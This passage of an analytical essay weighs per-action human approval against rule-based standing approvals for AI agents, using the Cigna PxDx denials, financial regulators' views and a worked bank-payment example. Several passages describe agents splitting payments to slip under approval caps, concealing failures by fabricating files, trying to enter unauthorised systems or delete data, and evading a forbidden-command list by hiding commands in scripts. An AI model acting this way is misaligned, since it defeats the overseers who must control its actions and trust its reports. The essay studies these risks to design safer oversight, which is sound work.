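In the second failure, software selected the cases. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the two did not match, the claim went into a batch for one of Cigna's doctors, who could sign the denials together.

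According to company documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 denials took about ten seconds and that the doctors did not open patients' files.

Claims that PxDx could not tell apart could differ in medically important ways. One patient had a vitamin D test because of bone pain, and it showed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary, but an outside reviewer later overturned the refusal. The claim's codes matched the pattern for denial, but the reason for the test was in the patient's medical file.

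Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. That is a fair point about treatment, but a patient may still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing, among other things, that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that an algorithm had in effect made it. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed professional to decide whether care was medically necessary, even when health insurers use AI or similar software to review claims.

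### What the accepted schemes have and the failures lacked

Five of the six schemes below come from binding rules, and IT standard changes come from voluntary practice.

| Scheme | Who gives the first approval | What may vary afterwards | What ends it | What shows the later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring payments | The customer, with strong authentication | The date | A change to the series, or cancellation | Payment records and counts of exempt payments |
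| Trusted payees | The customer, with strong authentication | The amount and date, chosen by the customer | Removal of the payee from the list | Payment records and counts of exempt payments |
| Hospital standing orders | Medical staff with nursing and pharmacy leaders | The patient, within set criteria | Withdrawal or replacement | An authenticated entry for each patient |
| Part 11 sessions | The signer, with all signature components | The records, each signed separately | The end of the session | A signature on each record |
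| Controlled-drug prescriptions | The prescriber, who marks each one | The drugs, for one patient | The login covers only what the prescriber has marked; later changes cancel it | A signed copy of each prescription and a monthly list |
| IT standard changes | Whoever manages changes | The date and the item changed | A change in the procedure or its risk | Usually a ticket for each change |

The clearest difference is whether the organisation is honest about what the approver did. When a bank skips authentication for the tenth payment in a series, it doesn't claim that the customer authenticated it. Stephan swore to the courts in his affidavits that he knew the facts. Cigna issued denials under the names of doctors who, if ProPublica's account is right, had not looked at the patients' files. In both cases, the organisation needed someone to judge each case, found that too slow, and kept the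 signature without the judgment. A bank would make the same mistake if it copied Brandt's name onto the approval record of every Northgate payment after the first.

A widely used hospital order may cover thousands of patients, so large numbers alone were not the problem at Cigna. Several groups of professionals examine a hospital order beforehand, and somebody checks each patient against its criteria. Cigna's software applied its criteria only to codes, and the doctor was supposed to account for what the codes left out.

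Who is harmed by a mistake also matters. A customer who sets up a recurring payment risks mainly their own money and so has good reason to notice an error. Mistakes in the affidavits and denials could harm homeowners and patients, who had no part in approving them, while the companies saved time or money by approving quickly. Complaints were a poor check on this. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx denial. The EU rules require providers using the risk-scoring exemption to measure fraud and have auditors check the figures, so oversight does not depend on complaints.

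Regulatory acceptance doesn't prove that these schemes work well, however. A prescriber can mark ten prescriptions as ready without reading any of them, and the DEA's log will look the same as if the prescriber had read them all. Hospital practitioners can authenticate standing orders just as mechanically. The rules ensure that somebody is responsible for each action and that an investigator can find the action later. But a person can approve an action without reviewing it carefully, as the experiments with permission prompts showed.

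### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Article 14 is safe partly because the bank's software has nothing left to decide once the customer has set the amount, payee and dates of a recurring payment. An agent, however, decides what to request next, and a standing approval lets that decision take effect without review. Article 14 therefore offers little support for automatically approving an agent's payments merely because the amount and payee stay the same.

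Hospital standing orders are a closer comparison because they leave room for judgment. But the person using the order is a trained professional who may stop if something about the patient seems wrong, and who can lose a licence or a job. An agent faces no such consequences. It may also follow hostile instructions in an invoice, a danger the hospital rule does not address.

An agent can also adapt its choices to the limits of its approval. If a gate refuses a payment of 4,800 euros but allows any payment of 480, an agent trying to finish its task might split the larger bill into ten parts, even without intending to deceive anyone. A fixed payment series cannot adapt in this way. The EU's limits for small payments come closest to addressing this problem, because they apply to the payments made since the last authentication taken together, instead of to each payment alone.

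An IT department can pre-approve a procedure because its steps are documented and have worked before. But if the bank replaces the model behind its payments agent, a year of correct Northgate payments is evidence only about the old model. Hospitals usually replace their nurses gradually, whereas a model update affects every decision the agent makes from then on. If the bank rents the model from another company, it may not control when the model is updated.

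Speed makes such errors worse. A hospital can review a standing order periodically because nurses treat patients one at a time, and colleagues are likely to notice if something goes badly wrong. An agent could make thousands of requests between two reviews. Review intervals that suit human work, such as the one-month interval for the DEA's list, may therefore be far too long for an agent, even if a person reads every line.

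## The arguments for and against automatic approval

Most people want an agent to ask before some steps but not all. They disagree about actions that have real consequences but recur in much the same form, such as paying Northgate 480 euros. Supporters of automatic approval mainly cite the limits of human reviewers. Opponents cite situations that people cannot foresee when they write a rule, and an organisation's obligations to the people its actions affect.

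### Attention, consistency and scale

A person can read only so many requests carefully, so every routine payment that Brandt checks leaves her less attention for an unusual one. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) compares approvers with the teams that watch corporate networks for intrusions. Those teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them, according to 2023 figures from the security company Vectra. Ou, a researcher in human-AI interaction, concludes that filtering requests by risk works better than asking a person about all of them.

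But a reviewer who gives less attention to routine payments won't necessarily give more to unusual ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to agents an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. The more of a job a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared for the rare cases in which they have to step in. If Brandt saw only the payments that software flagged, after a year she might not remember what a normal Northgate invoice looks like. The paper recommends that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Much of the research it cites is about people who write or program with AI, so that research doesn't show how quickly someone who approves payments would lose the skill.

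A written rule also treats identical payments the same way, whereas Brandt might accept a missing delivery note on a busy Friday and refuse one on Monday. An auditor can check every payment against one rule, but nobody wrote down the judgments behind hundreds of separate manual approvals. Ou considers fixed rules the most reliable first layer of control because their results are predictable and auditable. IMDA adds that safeguards written into prompts tend to differ from one user to the next.

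The drawback of consistency is that a mistake in the rule recurs every time the rule is applied. Ou mentions the coding tool Cursor, which had a list of forbidden commands. There were four ways around the list, including hiding a command inside a script, and Cursor's makers deprecated the list. A standing approval is safer than such a list because it specifies what the agent may do, so anything unforeseen goes to a person. Even then, an auditor who finds that all 52 Northgate payments in a year matched the rule knows that the gate worked, but not whether the goods arrived.

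The argument from scale depends on the number of payments. Brandt took at most 143 seconds to approve the first Northgate payment. At that rate, checking a weekly payment for a year would take her about two hours, which is a small burden. If the bank paid a thousand suppliers every week, the checks would take more than 2,000 hours a year, longer than a full-time employee works. IMDA has volumes like this in mind when it calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical.

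An opponent can accept the arithmetic and still argue that a bank without the staff to check its agent's payments should give the agent fewer payments to make, because a shortage of reviewers doesn't make unreviewed payments safe. Mitchell and colleagues suggest one intermediate option, batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and a person examines all of it together. Brandt could then see Monday's forty payments on one screen, with their total. This would reveal patterns that aren't visible in single requests, although a fraudulent payment might be easier to miss in a long list, as the DEA feared for prescriptions.

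### Approvals that nobody has read

If Brandt approves 51 of the year's 52 payments without reading them, the bank's records will contain 51 misleading entries. A supervisor would overestimate how closely the bank had checked its agent, and a colleague who relied on Brandt's check might skip their own. If a standing approval had released the payments instead, an accurate record would show that nobody had looked at them.

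*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, from an agent under full human control to a fully autonomous one whose user only observes. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver". In a passage Ou quotes, the paper argues that if a user can enable a fourth-level agent with a simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a fully autonomous agent. Ou goes further and concludes that fatigue makes approving every tool call no more secure than no approval.

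That conclusion is too strong. IMDA adapted its degrees of human involvement from the same paper, and in its version an agent whose user is an approver asks only at critical steps or when something fails. The original claim therefore concerns a user who agrees without much thought to an agent that already does most things alone, and it is little evidence about someone who examines each payment. In the experiments, people whose whole task was to approve or refuse still stopped many of the bad actions, which also contradicts Ou's version. A bank that removed Brandt's check would miss whatever she still catches, so it would need another control that catches at least as much.

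Mitchell and colleagues share the worry about empty approvals and foresee users who "certify actions whose consequences they cannot anticipate". They also describe how unread approvals could make agents worse, because developers often use approvals as a signal when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and users will then read even less carefully. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it. The same could happen with standing approvals if a developer counted forty automatic payments as forty signs that Brandt was satisfied.

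The paper's remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals and to support them properly when they give one. An organisation should specify what the agent may do without approval, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgment. For the remaining requests, it can have approvers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. It can also schedule breaks and ensure that no approver benefits personally from saying yes. Despite its title, the paper therefore supports automatic approval for some actions.

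The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This explains why approving is harder than searching, but it doesn't show that approvers can't improve, and the paper itself proposes training them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that require more thought, and that measuring approvers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

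### Accountability for the whole system

Some financial regulators doubt that a person in the loop is the best safeguard. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international standard setter, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. In the speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the length of software tasks the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Seers (2026) wrote for Reuters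 that the speech marked a possible change of course, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

Regulated firms had already told the Bank something similar. In a summary of three roundtables held in late 2025, the Bank of England (2026) noted that the use of agents challenged the idea of keeping a human in the loop. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes of whole systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the same concern among members of a forum that advises the Bank. The firms' agreement is weaker support than it appears, because they save money when they need fewer approvals.

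Under this approach, a senior manager at the bank would answer for the payments agent as a whole, including which systems it can reach, how staff test it and how many wrong payments it makes. One advantage over single approvals is that a manager with monthly figures would notice if the agent had doubled the number of invoices it pays, while Brandt, who sees one request at a time, might not.

However, a manager who is accountable for results may learn of a fraudulent payment only after the money has gone. Overall accountability gives that manager a reason to set up good checks, and Brandt's approval may well be one of them. Breeden's remark fits this reading, since she doubted that people could approve all of an agent's actions but did not suggest that they should approve none. Nikhil Rathi, who heads the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also asked for both accountability and human oversight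 in a speech that month, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). In a passage quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), he said that accountability for regulated activities and outcomes "must remain clear" and that systems need "the right human oversight".

The FSB's guidance also combines the two. According to the law firm Freshfields, its June 2026 draft described six forms of human oversight, from direct approval of every decision to high-level command. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that the limits of human review at scale shaped these recommendations. The news site TechInformed reported that, for transactions, the draft advised firms to consider human approval or dual authorisation above certain thresholds, restrictions on direct access to payment systems, and audit trails of agents' actions.

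In its final version of October 2026, the FSB asks for more human involvement. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two of the changes. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they "do not reason like humans". Comparing agents to staff was also risky for accountability, because an agent cannot share the blame for a bad payment as an employee can.

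DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists twelve voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and risks. A bank that followed them could set its approval threshold above 480 euros, but it should be able to explain why it chose that threshold. FINRA's suggestion that agents have no access to payment systems is considerably stricter.

### How a standing approval can go wrong

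When Brandt approved the first Northgate payment one Monday, she judged only that payment's invoice and delivery. Opponents of standing approvals argue that her approval has no bearing on any later payment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' findings on stored approvals support this argument.

But a standing approval can be a separate decision about a kind of payment, rather than an old judgment applied to new cases. Hospital leaders make a similar decision about a kind of treatment when they adopt a standing order. To approve payments this way, the bank has to list in advance the facts that would have changed Brandt's mind. The list for an office supplier is short, and software can check most of it, but for many other decisions nobody could complete such a list.

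Exceptions also tend to widen. Once 480 euros for Northgate passes without review, 520 euros seems a small step, and so does a second supplier of the same kind. The FSB's draft describes a similar pattern in whole institutions, which often try AI in less critical operations first and extend it to critical ones as they "gain comfort with use". Comfort is weak evidence of safety, especially if nobody has been checking the results, so the draft advises firms to reassess a use before they scale it up. Some products widen exceptions by design. Ou describes one, HumanLayer, that learns from a user's earlier approvals which similar requests to let through. Salerno and colleagues warned against exactly this inference.

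Human standards slip as well, usually without a record, as when Brandt gradually stops opening invoices. When the bank widens a written rule, the new version carries a date and an author, and an auditor can count how many more payments it allows. This defence of automatic approval works for rules that people write and revise, but not when software extends its own exemptions, because then no person has decided on the change.

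A fraudster who discovers that Northgate's invoices for 480 euros are paid without anyone reading them can exploit this by sending invoices for that amount. An agent might use the same gap without hostile intent, because payments that need no approval finish sooner. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing to hide a problem. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files. Outsiders can also manipulate an agent into acting against its owner. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report describes a large life insurance company that found in testing that its agents could be steered into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and that one tried to delete data files.

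Human approvers are predictable too. An attacker can exhaust them with harmless requests, or learn that they never open attachments. A bank can make an exemption less predictable by sending a random share of exempt payments to a person for review, and can limit the damage by capping their total. An attentive person still has an advantage over a rule the attacker has read, because the person may ask a question the attacker did not prepare for.

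### Who answers for the fortieth payment

Opponents of automatic approval argue that a person should approve each action so that somebody clearly answers for it. Their concern is that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties take part in an agent's life cycle, as IMDA warns. For example, suppose the fortieth Northgate payment goes to a fraudster. Brandt approved the standing rule nine months earlier, her manager renewed it, an engineer programmed the check, and an outside company updated the model, but none of them saw the payment.

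An individual approval does record who approved the action, but that person may not be the one who should be held responsible. If the approval screen had hidden the supplier's new account number, the record would name Brandt, although whoever designed the screen could have prevented the loss more easily. Mitchell and colleagues similarly object that users are left to do almost all of the oversight but lack the means to do it.

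Organisations can instead divide the duties beforehand. In one of IMDA's case studies, the professional services firm PwC Singapore does this for agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and appropriate human oversight. The development team is responsible for the design and for handling model changes, a risk team advises on controls, and a specialist approves the text before anyone relies on it. The FSB's draft also lists the allocation of accountability among the things firms can document for each use of AI. It reports that some banks "certify" an agent for use within defined boundaries and record those boundaries.

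At the bank, Brandt could be accountable for the scope of the standing approval, the engineers for the gate that applies it, and a named manager for the decision to keep it running. People would then be accountable for the fortieth payment even though nobody approved it individually. But unless each of them has enough information and authority to stop the agent, the bank has only decided in advance whom to blame. PwC's example does not show that dividing responsibility this way is enough by itself, because a person there still approves every text.

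### Decisions owed to the person affected

A loan applicant or a jobseeker may be entitled to have a person consider their case, even if it closely resembles the last one. The GDPR partly reflects this view, with exceptions. X0PA, a recruitment software company described in IMDA's framework, leaves shortlisting and final selection to human recruiters and trains them to notice when an agent has misread an unusual career path.

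There are two arguments for having a person review each case. Cases that look alike in a database may differ in ways that matter, so review can make decisions more accurate. Review also respects the applicants, who can reasonably expect somebody to listen to them even if the result stays the same. Only the second argument would still apply if the agent were perfectly accurate.

Supporters of automatic approval can reply that an official who signs fifty refusals in a few minutes isn't considering anyone's case, as the Cigna case suggests. Applicants might be better served by a quick decision that the organisation openly calls automatic, followed by a serious appeal to a person. The FSB's draft mentions such "contest" mechanisms, according to Freshfields. This is a good answer for people who appeal, but many will not, so an appeal is a poor substitute for a proper first decision when someone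 could lose their home because of a mistake.

### Which disputes evidence can settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts the bank could check. It could measure how many faulty payments Brandt catches, how quickly exemptions widen, and how often agents use them in ways nobody intended. To test the argument from attention, it could randomly split its approvers into two groups for three months. One group would see every payment and the other only the exceptions, and the bank would plant the same unusual, faulty invoices in both groups' work. If the second group caught more of them, supporters of automatic approval would be right about attention, at least at that bank.

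No such test can determine who should answer for the fortieth payment, or whether an applicant is owed a human decision, because those questions depend on the law and on what people consider fair. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's comparison concerns risk, so even if it is correct, an organisation may still want a named person who had a real chance to refuse. Anthropic's model reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, which is a good reason to use such a model as a check, but does not make the model answerable to anyone for a refused loan.

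Conversely, a clear line of responsibility doesn't show that an agent makes few mistakes. If the bank names a manager for every agent but never samples the agents' payments, it knows whom to question after a loss but not how likely a loss is.

### A supplier payment and a refused benefit claim

If the Northgate payment is wrong, the bank itself bears most of the loss. Whether the payment is right depends almost entirely on a few facts that software can compare, such as the invoice, the delivery, the account and the total paid. Brandt's review adds little if the gate checks these facts, but if it checks only the payee and the amount, the objections about changed circumstances and predictable exemptions are decisive.

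The bank also gains little from automating this one payment, since Brandt would save two hours a year at most. Extending the rule to similar suppliers would save more time, but a single error in it could then release more money.

Suppose a public authority uses an agent to process claims for help with rent. In March, Rosa Marten applies without proof of income. The agent proposes a refusal with reason code 14, "income not proven", and Paul Adler, a benefits officer, reads the file and approves it. Marten applies again in June, still without proof of income, and the agent proposes the same refusal in a tool call that is identical except for the date. But this time she has enclosed a letter explaining that her employer has closed and nobody can issue the payslips.

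A standing approval keyed on the claimant and the reason code would refuse her again. The authority should add a condition that sends Adler any claim that comes with a letter, but a different claimant might explain the same problem by telephone, or be in hospital and explain nothing. The objection that each approval concerns one moment is much stronger here than for Northgate, because the authority cannot list most of the facts that matter in people's lives, as the bank can for Northgate.

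Consistency still matters, because claimants in the same position should get the same answer. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, set a precedent in English law in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The ministry refused investment grants for any item that cost less than 25 pounds. British Oxygen had spent more than four million pounds on gas cylinders that cost about 20 pounds each, so it received no grant for them. The judges accepted that a body with many similar applications may adopt a firm rule, provided that it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The authority may therefore keep its rule about proof of income, but Marten's letter contains something new, so somebody has to read it before applying the rule to her.

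The other arguments change as well. Limited attention is a problem for Adler, who may face hundreds of claims a week, but a gate that picked out unusual requests would miss Marten's case, because the unusual part is in her file and not in the agent's request. Outside fraud is less of a risk, because nobody steals money through a refusal. The danger comes from the authority's own incentives. If the authority judged the agent by how many claims it closed, and refusals under code 14 needed no approval, the agent could learn to use that code too readily.

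The two cases differ most in responsibility. The bank can absorb a loss of 480 euros and correct its rule. A wrong refusal could leave Marten unable to pay her rent, and she had no say in how the authority set up its agent. If the letter carries Adler's name, she will reasonably assume that he considered what she wrote. This objection would remain even if 99 of every 100 automatic refusals were correct, because the hundredth claimant would have lost support without anyone reading their explanation.

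Where the law allows, the authority could still save officers' time by having software grant claims that plainly meet every condition and leaving proposed refusals to Adler. The public would pay for some wrong awards, but Adler would read the letters of claimants like Marten before they lost the money.

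## How a limited standing approval works and is recorded

Even for a payment as simple as Northgate's, a standing approval has to be a decision about a whole series of payments. Someone with authority over the series must make that decision, and a written grant must set the approval's limits. The records must also show which payments went out without anyone looking at them.

### Proposal and approval

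Suppose Brandt has approved ten Northgate payments by mid-March 2026 and proposes a standing approval for the next quarter. Before anyone decides, a colleague who has not seen her decisions compares the ten payments with their invoices, delivery notes and account statements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise advises using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

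Brandt cannot approve the proposal because the thirteen payments of 480 euros total 6,240 euros, and her limit is 5,000. Under IMDA's limit, nobody should give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the bank should apply this to the total as well as to each payment. The proposal therefore goes to Jonas Feld, the head of payments, who may approve up to 25,000 euros per supplier.

Feld's screen has to show him the consequences of the whole series. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a design for agents whose users change their instructions. Its confirmation message lists the exact action and its material consequences. In one test, a booking would forfeit $152, which the call's arguments did not mention, and the system required separate approval for that loss. The message also states that the user's confirmation allows one new action and "does not replay an old approval".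 Feld's screen needs to warn him instead that his approval may release 13 payments totaling 6,240 euros, most of them without review.

### The Northgate grant

Feld approves the grant on 26 March. The bank has already amended its payment policy, because version 14 required a person to approve every supplier payment.

| Part | Standing approval SA-17, version 1 |
|---|---|
| Approver | Jonas Feld, head of payments, on 26 March 2026 at 15:20; limit of 25,000 euros per supplier under delegation letter 140 |
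| Proposer | Helen Brandt |
| Basis | Supplier payments policy, version 15, rule 4 |
| Agent | Supplier payments agent, deployment D-31 |
| What must stay the same | Operation "release payment"; payee Northgate Supplies; account ending 7730 |
| What must be new | An open invoice that no earlier payment has used, with a matching delivery note |
| Cap per payment | 480.00 euros |
| Caps for the series | One payment per calendar week; 13 payments; 6,240.00 euros |
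| Validity | 1 April to 30 June 2026, with no automatic renewal |
| Excluded acts | Payments in advance, part payments of a larger invoice, and payments on a disputed invoice |
| Cancelling events | A new model, new instructions or new tools for the agent; a change in Northgate's name, owner or bank details; a confirmed wrong payment; a change to rule 4 |
| Sampling | The gate holds one payment in five, chosen at random, for a reviewer other than Brandt |

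The match key consists of the rows on what must stay the same and what must be new. The exclusions apply even if a payment meets every other condition. For example, the agent cannot pay a bill for 4,800 euros in ten weekly parts.

The caps work only if the gate counts retries correctly. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and left it unclear whether each action had succeeded. In 39.8 per cent of 10,152 runs, the agent requested an equivalent action. The rate was 58 per cent when the confirmation was lost and 46 per cent after a timeout. A gate that issued a new permission for each request could let an agent pay twice on one approval.

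The CapLease system keeps one lasting record for each human confirmation, listing the action, the number of permitted uses, the validity period and the policy version. A repeated request is matched to this record and does not get a new allowance. CapLease reserves a use before it calls the tool, and retries keep the same reference number. In 7,896 tests with limits of one, two, five or ten uses, it never exceeded the limit. To rule out double payments, however, the payment system must also recognise a repeated reference. CapLease ties each record to one exact action, so the bank would have to extend the design to cover invoices that change every week.

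Overlapping grants can also let an agent exceed a cap. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with one permission to delete object B and another to delete object A, each valid once. If someone widens the first permission to cover either object, the agent can delete A twice. Similarly, if the bank had a second grant for office suppliers in general, Northgate could receive 480 euros twice in one week. The gate should therefore count all payments to Northgate together, whichever grant allows them.

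### A payment that nobody reviewed

On Monday 4 May 2026, the agent makes the fourth payment under SA-17. The table contains the record of this payment, and every entry also has the operation ID P-9204.

| Event and time | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request, 10:08:12 | **Agent:** supplier payments agent, deployment D-31. **Call:** release payment; payee Northgate Supplies; 480.00 euros. **Looked up by the bank's software:** account ending 7730; open invoice N-2388; matching delivery note. **Fingerprint of the call:** 5c1e…a9. |
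| Rule check, 10:08:13 | **Policy:** supplier payments, version 15. **Rule 4,** a valid standing approval may replace individual approval: applies. **Conditions of SA-17, version 1:** all met. **Already used:** 3 payments, 1,440.00 euros. **Cancelling events:** none. **Random draw:** not selected for review. **Rules not evaluated:** none. **Fingerprint of the account, invoice and delivery data:** 41b7…c3. |
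| Decision, 10:08:13 | **Result:** allowed automatically by the approval gate. **Authority:** standing approval SA-17, version 1. **Approver of this payment:** none. **Human review of this payment:** none. |
| Execution, 10:08:14 | **Reserved:** payment 4 of 13. **Checks:** both fingerprints match; SA-17 still valid. **Sent to the payment system:** Northgate Supplies, account ending 7730, 480.00 euros. |
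| Outcome, 10:08:15 | **Result:** success. **Payment system's reference:** T-96052. **Used so far:** 4 payments, 1,920.00 euros. |

The call has the same fingerprint as the one Brandt approved on 12 January, but the decision event is different. A supervisor who looks up T-96052 finds that nobody reviewed the payment and that the bank relied on SA-17. The grant shows that Feld approved the series, when he approved it, and within what limits.

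The bank must not copy Feld's or Brandt's name into the approver field. Feld never saw invoice N-2388, and Brandt only proposed the grant. A copied name would repeat the fault of the foreclosure affidavits and distort the bank's figures on how quickly and how often its approvers say yes. If the random draw had selected the payment, the gate would have held it for review, and the decision event would contain the reviewer's name.

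### When review is worth its cost

A simple rule helps the bank decide which payments a grant might cover. Reviewing each payment pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Let *p* be the chance that a payment is wrong, *d* the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong payment, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the bank expects to lose *pL* per payment. With review, it spends *c* and expects to lose *p*(1 − *d*)*L* through errors the reviewer misses. Review therefore reduces the expected loss by *pdL*, at a cost of *c*.

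Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones, and a review costs 1.50 euros. If a wrong payment loses 480 euros, the expected saving from a review, *pdL*, is 0.29 euros, so a review costs about five times what it saves. If the loss is 50,000 euros, a review saves 30 euros on average, or twenty times its cost. A review breaks even at a loss of 2,500 euros. These inputs are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If more than about one Northgate payment in 190 were wrong, reviewing all of them would save more than it cost.

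Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, present a similar model that assumes reviewers catch every error but allows for unreviewed errors that spread. The expected cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

In this formula *a* is the share of actions without review, *h* is the expected harm from one such action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If *β* is zero, the cheapest choice is to review everything or nothing. If errors spread and *h* is below *c*, reviewing some actions can be cheapest. With the book's illustrative *β* of 1.5 and the Northgate figures (*h* = 0.48, *c* = 1.50), the bank would leave 71 per cent of payments unreviewed. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent, so the model supports checking some payments but can't determine how many.

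*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a whole process. It accounts for how often an agent is expected to reach each kind of decision, so a cheap review can still add up to a large expense if the agent needs it at every step.

The break-even rule omits several things that can matter more than the cost of a review:

- **Rights.** Where the law requires a human decision, Darapaneni and colleagues set the unreviewed share to zero, whatever the cost. The rule can also make a wrongly refused rent claim look cheap, because the loss falls on the claimant and may never appear in the authority's accounts.
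- **Linked errors.** A clerk who misreads a vendor's page places one bad order, whereas an agent may repeat the mistake until somebody stops it, which in the book's example takes forty orders. If a wrong account number misdirected all 13 Northgate payments, *L* would be 6,240 euros and *pdL* 3.74 euros. Checking the account once, when the grant begins or the number changes, therefore pays even though checking every payment does not.
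- **Rare disasters.** A one-in-a-million chance of losing 500,000 euros gives a *pdL* of 0.30 euros, almost the same as a Northgate payment. But such a loss could ruin a small firm, and nobody can estimate so small a chance from ordinary experience.
- **Changed behaviour.** The rule treats *p* as fixed, but fraudsters who learn that nobody reads certain invoices may send more of them.

The rule also leaves out the cost of granting the approval. Reviewing one payment in five instead of all 13 would save the bank about 15.60 euros a quarter. This is probably less than the value of the time Brandt and Feld spend granting it, unless the bank can use the same template for many suppliers.

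### How much a clean sample proves

The bank assumed that one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and random sampling can test that assumption. If a reviewer checks *n* independent payments and finds no error, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. At that limit, a clean sample would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is larger than about 30

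After 300 clean payments, the error rate could therefore still be as high as about 1 per cent. The ten payments that Brandt's colleague checked are too few for the short formula, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26 per cent. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

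Under the bank's break-even rule, 300 clean payments are not enough to show that review wastes money. The error rate could still be 1 per cent, and at that rate reviewing a Northgate payment would save 2.88 euros and cost 1.50. The bank would need about 576 clean payments to rule out error rates at which review saves more than it costs, and about 3,000 to support its assumed rate of one in 1,000.

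Even if the bank reviewed every weekly payment to Northgate, reaching 300 reviewed payments would take almost six years. With similar grants for forty suppliers, it could review one payment in five and reach 300 in about nine months. But pooling assumes that the suppliers are alike, and a good average can hide one bad supplier. The payments must also be independent. Thirteen payments to the same wrong account repeat one mistake, and even if the account is right, they reveal little about whether other suppliers' accounts are correct.

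Brandt's past approvals do not count as clean payments, because a tired reviewer may have missed errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a study reports finding none. Factories face the same problem when they judge a batch by inspecting a few items. *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes* (2023) describes the idea that inspectors make no mistakes as a "blind assumption" of such methods.

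If the bank knows the share *d* of errors that its reviewers catch, it can correct for the ones they miss. After *n* payments with no error found, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). For 300 such payments, the limit is 1.7 per cent if reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, and about 7 per cent if they are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The bank does not know *d* for Brandt's old approvals, so it cannot calculate a limit from them. For new samples, it can estimate *d* by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

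The people who check the sample can tire too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the organisation should slow the process down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. At the bank, a busy week should therefore delay some payments instead of shrinking the sample.

The count restarts when the model changes, because the 3/*n* limit holds only if every payment in the sample came from the same process. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to the current situation. After a model change, the 300 clean payments are still valid evidence, but they no longer apply. Some evidence carries over, such as proof that Northgate's invoices matched its deliveries, because it never depended on the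 agent.

IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined prompts, and a full review for model updates. SA-17 is stricter and ends if the agent's instructions change at all. This rule is easy to enforce, but it may tempt the bank to put off useful corrections. A later version could double the sampling after a minor change and cancel the approval only for new models or tools.

### Renewal, cancellation and withdrawal

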